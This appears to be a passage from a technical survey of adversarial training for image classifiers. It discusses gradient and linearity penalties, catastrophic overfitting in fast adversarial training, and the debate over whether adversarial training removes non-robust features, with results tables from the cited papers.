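| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE recovers between 83% and 90% of the robust accuracy without directly penalising the gradient's size. In logistic regression, keeping the curvature low also keeps the gradient small for correctly classified inputs. The slope of the loss along a given direction is $pa$ and its curvature is $p(1-p)a^2$, where $a$ is the slope of the score in that direction. When an input is correctly classified, $p$ is below one half, so the squared slope can't exceed the curvature.

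For the wide network, 100 steps of PGD reduced accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack did less damage, leaving 44.5%. This makes serious gradient masking unlikely, although better attacks did somewhat more damage. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) attacked a published CURE network by aiming at every wrong class in turn. Its accuracy fell to 37.6%, compared with 44.5% for a published adversarially trained network.

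Qin and colleagues measured how far the loss departs from its linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\big| .$$

By the triangle inequality, no permitted $\delta$ can change the loss by more than $|\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$. The first term is what the first-order expansion accounts for, and the second is everything it misses. Their *local linearity regularisation*, LLR, penalises both. They retrained the competing methods on the same wide network with smooth units, and attacked all of them at 8/255 with increasing strength:

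| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training comes first under the weak and the strong attack and third under the strongest. Its accuracy falls by eight points from the weak attack to the strongest, compared with three for LLR. Qin and colleagues suspect some masking in ordinary adversarial training, so the problem may not be limited to the penalties.

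On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy and adversarial training reached 39.7%, measured on 1,000 images. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same hardware because its search took two steps, compared with 30 for the attack used in adversarial training. At 16/255, neither method exceeded 7%.

LLR is the most successful penalty here, but it also has the most in common with the attack it replaces. It still searches the ball, but for the point where the linear approximation is worst rather than the point where the loss is highest. It also still uses the loss at that point, computed with the copied label. These results support a version of the penalty explanation in which adversarial training controls the gradient at the image and keeps it from changing nearby.

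### Catastrophic overfitting

The first-order expansion suggests that FGSM training should be enough, since it penalises the L1 norm of the gradient. In practice it can end in catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to PGD. Qin and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and applied their strongest attack:

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
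|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The departure from linearity $\gamma$ was on the order of 10 for the networks trained with one or two steps and on the order of 0.1 for those trained with four or more. The error of a linear approximation is therefore very large in the first two networks, since a cross-entropy loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the correct class.

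A single-step attack tests only the corner of the ball that the gradient at the clean image points to. Training can lower the loss at that corner by making the whole ball safe, or by bending the loss so that the gradient points to a harmless corner. Suppose that on the way to the corner the loss is $0.1+8t(1-t)$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the corner. FGSM computes a slope of 8 at the clean image, jumps to $t=1$ and evaluates the loss there as 0.1, although the loss halfway there is 2.1. The training loss is therefore low, and nothing in the procedure would correct the bend. A gradient penalty would still penalise the slope of 8, so it differs from FGSM training in this case, even though the two agree to first order.

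*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the collapse using *gradient alignment*, the cosine between the input gradients at the clean image and at a random point in the ball. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear. During FGSM training it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data, just as the robustness disappeared. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the collapse depended largely on one filter. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse.

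Penalties on nonlinearity prevent the collapse, which suggests that the loss of linearity helps cause it. With two-step searches, LLR had 44.5% robust accuracy under the attack that reduced two-step adversarial training to zero. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a similar penalty to single-step training. But *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found that, in a simple network, high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

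The question is still open in 2026. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a *backdoor*, a planted pattern that a network learns to treat as a signal for a particular answer. On this account, the network learns to read the class from the FGSM perturbation itself, much as in label leaking. They repair collapsed networks with methods designed against backdoors, such as a round of ordinary training, and also limit unusually large weights. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to weight drift. Neither explanation rules out the failure of the linear approximation, and both may describe how the network's loss becomes curved.

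### Theory and experiments at small budgets

The first-order penalty is most reliable when the budget is tiny, and two papers from 2026 work in that range. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) uses the penalty to explain why adversarially trained networks have sparse *saliency maps*. These maps show how strongly each pixel influences the network's output, and in a sparse map most of the weight is on a few pixels.

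They start from the total-variation form of adversarial training for two classes, add ordinary weight decay, and consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The numbers of training images $n$ and hidden units go to infinity while the budget and the weight decay go to zero at matching rates, for instance both as $n^{-1/3}$. The trained networks then approach, along a subsequence, a classifier $f$ with the lowest possible clean loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

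$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\|\nabla f(x)\|_*\big]+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B},$$

where $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ is the least weight decay with which a network can represent $f$, and $\alpha$ is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget.

For max-norm attacks, the first term is the average L1 norm of the gradient, which favours sparse gradients. The gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0.71,0.71)$ have the same Euclidean length, but their L1 norms are 1 and 1.41. The theorem gives an input-gradient penalty for actual networks trained on finite data, whereas Bungert and Stinson had needed arbitrary classifiers and the full distribution. It still assumes that the inputs fill a bounded region with no gaps, and its total-variation objective equals adversarial training only for certain losses, such as the absolute error. The result holds as the attack budget goes to zero, so it doesn't settle what happens at a budget of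 8/255.

Every penalty so far requires differentiating with respect to the input. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) showed that this isn't necessary for small perturbations. A ReLU layer sets the negative entries of a vector $z$ to zero. This is the same as computing $z-v(v\cdot z)$, where $v$ is the negative part of $z$ scaled to length 1. For example, if $z=(3,-4,-3)$, then $v=(0,-0.8,-0.6)$ and $v\cdot z=5$, so the result is $(3,0,0)$. When every layer is written this way, a network of $\ell$ layers becomes a fixed linear map plus a correction that responds to at most $\ell-1$ directions in the input. The weights and the values already computed in the forward pass determine these directions, and the method penalises the network's response along them.

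On MNIST, these few directions accounted for most of the damage. Attacks succeeded on 28.0% of images. That rate fell to 9.2% when Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation in the identified directions, but only to 25.4% when they removed the same number of random directions. Training with the penalty took as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched 40-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, and three-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2%.

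An MNIST digit typically has a Euclidean length of about 9, so a 2% perturbation has length 0.18, which is too small to change even one pixel by a fifth of its range. Beyond these limits, multi-step training produced more robust networks. Johnson and Rim attribute this to perturbations large enough to leave the linear piece around the image, because their expansion no longer describes the network outside that piece.

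## Does adversarial training change which features a network learns?

A penalty on slopes limits how sharply a network's output reacts to small changes in the image, but it doesn't specify which patterns the network uses to recognise the image. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the choice of patterns explains why adversarial training improves robustness. Images contain patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training picks these patterns up because they improve accuracy. On this account, adversarial training works because it stops the network from using them.

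### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, $y=\pm1$, a feature is *useful* if $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]>0$, so that it tends to agree with the label. It is *robust* if some of this agreement survives an attack:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0 .$$

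As an example, let the first input equal the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 784 further inputs is $0.05y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5. One of these alone is nearly worthless, but their average is an excellent guide to the class. A max-norm budget of 0.1 reverses it:

| Feature | Accuracy | $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ | Accuracy under attack | $\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]$ under attack |
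|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 95% | 0.90 | 95% | 0.80 |
| Average of the other 784 | 99.7% | 0.94 | 0.3% | $-0.94$ |

Ordinary training encourages the network to rely on the average because it is the better predictor. In adversarial training, the attack shifts the average to indicate the wrong class, but the example keeps its original label, so relying on the average raises the loss. Treating the average as evidence for the opposite class wouldn't help either, because the attack would then shift it the other way.

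### A training set built from a robust network

If robustness depends on features, removing the non-robust ones from the data should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially. Let $g(x)$ be the activations in its last hidden layer, which are the features it bases its decision on.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random, whatever its class.
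3. Alter the second image by gradient descent until its activations nearly match $g(x)$.
4. Give the altered image the label of $x$.

Whatever the robust network ignores should still come from the randomly chosen image, which has nothing to do with the label. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on both sets without any attack and tested them with PGD on the original test images, under Euclidean budgets:

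| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, set built from the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, set built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |

The new network in the last row was trained with no attack and no penalty on gradients. Its training included a little weight decay, but so did the control's. Adversarial training of the first network could affect the new one only through the altered images. Hard examples or a penalty during the new network's own training therefore can't be the immediate cause of its robustness.

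It is less certain how much robustness there is to explain. Ilyas and colleagues tested with up to 2,500 PGD steps and a second attack, but both attacks follow gradients. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) rebuilt the data set from a network trained against max-norm attacks and tested four kinds of network at 8/255. A small convolutional network had 52.9% accuracy under PGD but 0.0% under AutoAttack, where none of the four exceeded 0.4%. The gradients had almost vanished at correctly classified images, a problem known as gradient masking. Tsilivis and colleagues report similar findings for the original Euclidean data set.

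Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, point out that these networks were trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images), which can make a large difference. Their own network kept 18.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, close to the original 21.9%, so some of the robustness seems to be real. But 18.9% is only about a quarter of the accuracy that adversarial training achieved, and the max-norm results are worse.

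### Learning from apparently wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own. They used an ordinary network to perturb each image towards a target class, within a Euclidean budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet pictures, and then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the result is a picture of a dog labelled "cat". In one version they chose the target at random, and in another they always took the next class in the list. New networks trained on these sets had the following accuracies on untouched test images with correct labels:

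| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine groups of animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test because the visible content of every picture consistently goes with the wrong label. A network that relied on that content would get almost every test image wrong. This is roughly what happened when Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.8%, but was 65.5% when they also shifted the test labels by one class.

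Adversarial training perturbs a picture but keeps its original label. For example, a picture of a dog perturbed towards "cat" is still labelled "dog", which teaches the network that the added cat features don't indicate a cat.

#### The distillation criticism

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a reply in *Distill*, argued that perturbations aren't needed for this result. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, then kept the 18,768 of the 50,000 training images that it got wrong, with its wrong answers as labels. A new network trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set.

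Wallace's explanation is *distillation*, in which one network learns to imitate another from its answers. Even wrong answers contain information about the network that gave them. In a more extreme example, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes as digits. A second network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is what they had proposed. Their experiments work when the second network has a different architecture, so it can't be copying the first one's weights. It must be learning features from the first network, and it would do badly on real test images if those features didn't generalise. They explain Wallace's result in the same way. A half-trained network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and green does help to recognise frogs.

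Ilyas and colleagues also cite a data set by Preetum Nakkiran, whose perturbations fool a network just as reliably but teach a new network nothing useful. If agreement with the first network's answers were enough, that data set should have worked too. This is a good reply to the claim that distillation makes the features unnecessary. It also means, as they accept, that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these *adversarial bugs*. Adversarial training has to protect against them too, and the loss of non-robust features doesn't explain how it does.

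Non-robust features may also be useful only with certain training methods. Li and colleagues built sets of robust and non-robust features from Tiny ImageNet and trained networks on them with several methods. With supervised training, the non-robust set gave 65% of the accuracy that real images gave, and the robust set gave 88%. With contrastive learning, which uses no labels and trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, the figures were 7% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This limits what one can conclude about the images themselves, but image classifiers usually train on labels, so they can still use the shortcuts. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that medical images contain useful non-robust features too.

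### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, propose that adversarial training removes a small contaminated part from each feature that ordinary training has already learned. In their theory, it does not discard non-robust features or learn new robust ones.

They assume *sparse coding*, a common model of images in which each image combines a few ingredients from a large stock:

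$$x=\mathbf{M}z+\xi .$$

The columns $\mathbf{M}_1,\dots,\mathbf{M}_d$ are the ingredients, which are mutually perpendicular, and $\xi$ is noise. The vector $z$ gives the amount of each ingredient, and only about $k$ of its $d$ entries are nonzero, with $k$ below $\sqrt d$. The label is the sign of $\sum_j w^\star_j z_j$, and each ingredient counts for or against the class with roughly equal weight.

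A good hidden unit for this task responds to one ingredient and has a threshold that blocks weak signals. Ordinary training almost finds such units. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that many of the weight vectors end up looking like this, up to scale and small factors:

$$w_i\;\approx\;\mathbf{M}_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\ne j}w^\star_{j'}\mathbf{M}_{j'} .$$

The sum is the *dense mixture*, which contains a little of every other ingredient. It builds up because each gradient step moves the weights in directions that correlate with the label on average, and the weighted sum of all ingredients is one of them. A natural image contains few ingredients, so it hardly activates the mixture, and ordinary training therefore does not remove it. An attacker can activate it by adding a little of every ingredient at once.

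Take a million ingredients, of which 400 occur in each image in amounts of $\pm0.05$, and let every $w^\star_j$ be 1 or $-1$. The image then has length 1 and a typical score of about 1. With one unit per ingredient, and ignoring what the thresholds subtract from active units, one can work out how long a perturbation must be to cancel that score:

| Classifier | What the attacker can use | Length needed |
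|---|---|---|
| Linear | All million ingredients directly | 0.001 |
| Units with dense mixtures | The mixtures in the 400 active units | 0.007 |
| Purified units | Only the 400 ingredients present | 0.05 |

The mixtures change the score of the clean image by only about 0.16, and in the right direction. Adversarial examples activate them far more strongly. The mixtures therefore cause a large loss during adversarial training, and gradient descent removes them.

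#### What the theorems cover

The proofs apply to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units arranged in symmetric pairs, with fixed output weights and thresholds that rise on a preset schedule. Ordinary training gives almost perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy at Euclidean budgets of about $1/\sqrt k$, even with weight decay and unlimited data. Adversarially training the resulting network then gives almost perfect robust accuracy for budgets just below $1/\sqrt k$, while changing the weights by a vanishing fraction of their size. A similar result holds for max-norm attacks.

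In the Euclidean result, training with a one-step gradient attack protects against every attack within the budget. Real networks trained with FGSM can lose all their robustness to PGD, so the theoretical model leaves out something important about them. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that low-degree polynomials and a standard linearised version of the network can't be robust on this kind of data, however they are trained. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that adversarial training needs larger networks.

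#### Experiments on deep networks

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. To examine a layer, they trained the network adversarially, froze the layers below it and reset the rest to random weights. They then trained the reset layers, first in the ordinary way and then adversarially. Ordinary training moved most units' weights far from their random starting values, and adversarial training then changed them little, as the theory predicts. Pictures of what activates the units became recognisable during adversarial training. The adversarial perturbations of ordinary networks were also denser than those of robust networks, meaning that it took more of the robust network's features to reconstruct them.

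After the ordinary training stage, robust accuracy was 0%, although all the lower layers kept their robust weights. Robust features in part of a network are therefore not enough to make the whole network robust, because the upper layers can combine them in a fragile way if nothing in the training discourages it.

The two feature explanations overlap. In the sparse-coding model, the weighted sum of all ingredients correlates with the label and a small perturbation reverses it, so it is a useful, non-robust feature as Ilyas and colleagues define it. They and Allen-Zhu and Li disagree about how the network contains this sum. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a feature to drop, while Allen-Zhu and Li find traces of it mixed into all the good features.

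### Later theory

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses how networks learn under ordinary and adversarial training when the data is built to contain strong robust features and weak but more numerous non-robust features. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends this kind of theory to networks that learn from a robust teacher network, and explains why a highly robust teacher can fail to make its student robust.

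In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that attacks exploit this overlap, and found that adversarial training reduces it. Elimadi (2026) suggested in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that the overlap shrinks because the network drops non-robust features and has fewer to represent.

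Elimadi tested this with a small model that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructs them. Thirty features were strong, with values up to 6, and seventy were weak, with values up to 0.2. After adversarial training, the model had dropped exactly the seventy weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The ordinarily trained model had dropped none at two of these levels. This result is not very surprising, because the attack budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. Dropping the weak features also does little harm to the model's performance, since they contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction error.

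Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tried the opposite on real networks. Their *anti-adversarial training* adds gradient steps that reverse adversarial training, to make a face-recognition network rely on non-robust features. They then ran attacks that try to reconstruct recognisable faces from the trained network. The attacks' success rate fell from 84% to 6.5% for a ResNet-152, while the network remained accurate on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the network stored less of what people see in a face. But the reconstruction attacks also follow gradients, so the training may also have made their search harder.

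### A rival to the penalty explanation, or its effect?

In simple models, a penalty and a change of features can describe the same solution. In the example with 784 weak inputs, a linear score can use either the first input or the average of the weak inputs. To separate the class means by the same amount, it needs a weight of about 1 on the first input or weights with an L1 norm of 20 on the weak inputs. An attack with a budget of 0.1 then reduces the margin by 0.1 if the score uses the first input and by 2 if it uses the average. The model stops using the average because the adversarial loss includes this norm.

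Ilyas and colleagues proved something similar for two Gaussian classes under Euclidean attacks, using a slightly simplified attacker and small budgets. An ordinary classifier gives each independent direction a weight of $\mu/v$, where $\mu$ is the class mean in that direction and $v$ the variance. Adversarial training learns the correct mean but replaces $v$ with

$$\frac v2+\frac1\lambda+\sqrt{\frac v\lambda+\frac{v^2}4},$$

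where $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. With $1/\lambda=0.1$, a direction with variance 1 keeps 84% of its weight, and one with variance 0.01 keeps 7%. Ridge regression also shrinks low-variance directions the most. Here these are the non-robust features, because a small step along them changes the score a lot.

Purification also fits the penalty explanation, provided that the penalty is on the input gradient. In the example with a million ingredients, the gradient of the score is about 160 long with the dense mixtures and 20 without them. A gradient penalty would therefore strongly discourage the mixtures, whereas the theorem shows that they build up even with weight decay. The dampened singular values that Roth and colleagues found in the Jacobians of robust networks could reflect the same change.

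So the feature explanation mostly describes what the penalty does inside the network. The main result it explains better than the penalty does is that a new network gained some robustness from a data set built from a robust network, without a penalty on its gradients. But Tsilivis and colleagues found masked gradients, which show that a network can also have small gradients without better features.

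One could test whether the two explanations coincide by applying that construction to a penalised network. This would involve training one network with PGD and another with a penalty on its input gradients, matched for clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack. One would then build a training set from each, train new networks on each set in the ordinary way with the same data augmentation, and attack them with AutoAttack. If the new networks are equally robust, the penalty leads to much the same features as adversarial training. If those trained on the penalised network's set have almost no robustness, like those trained on a control set built from an ordinary network, the penalty has only flattened the network's response to fragile features, and adversarial training changes the features in a way that the penalty doesn't.
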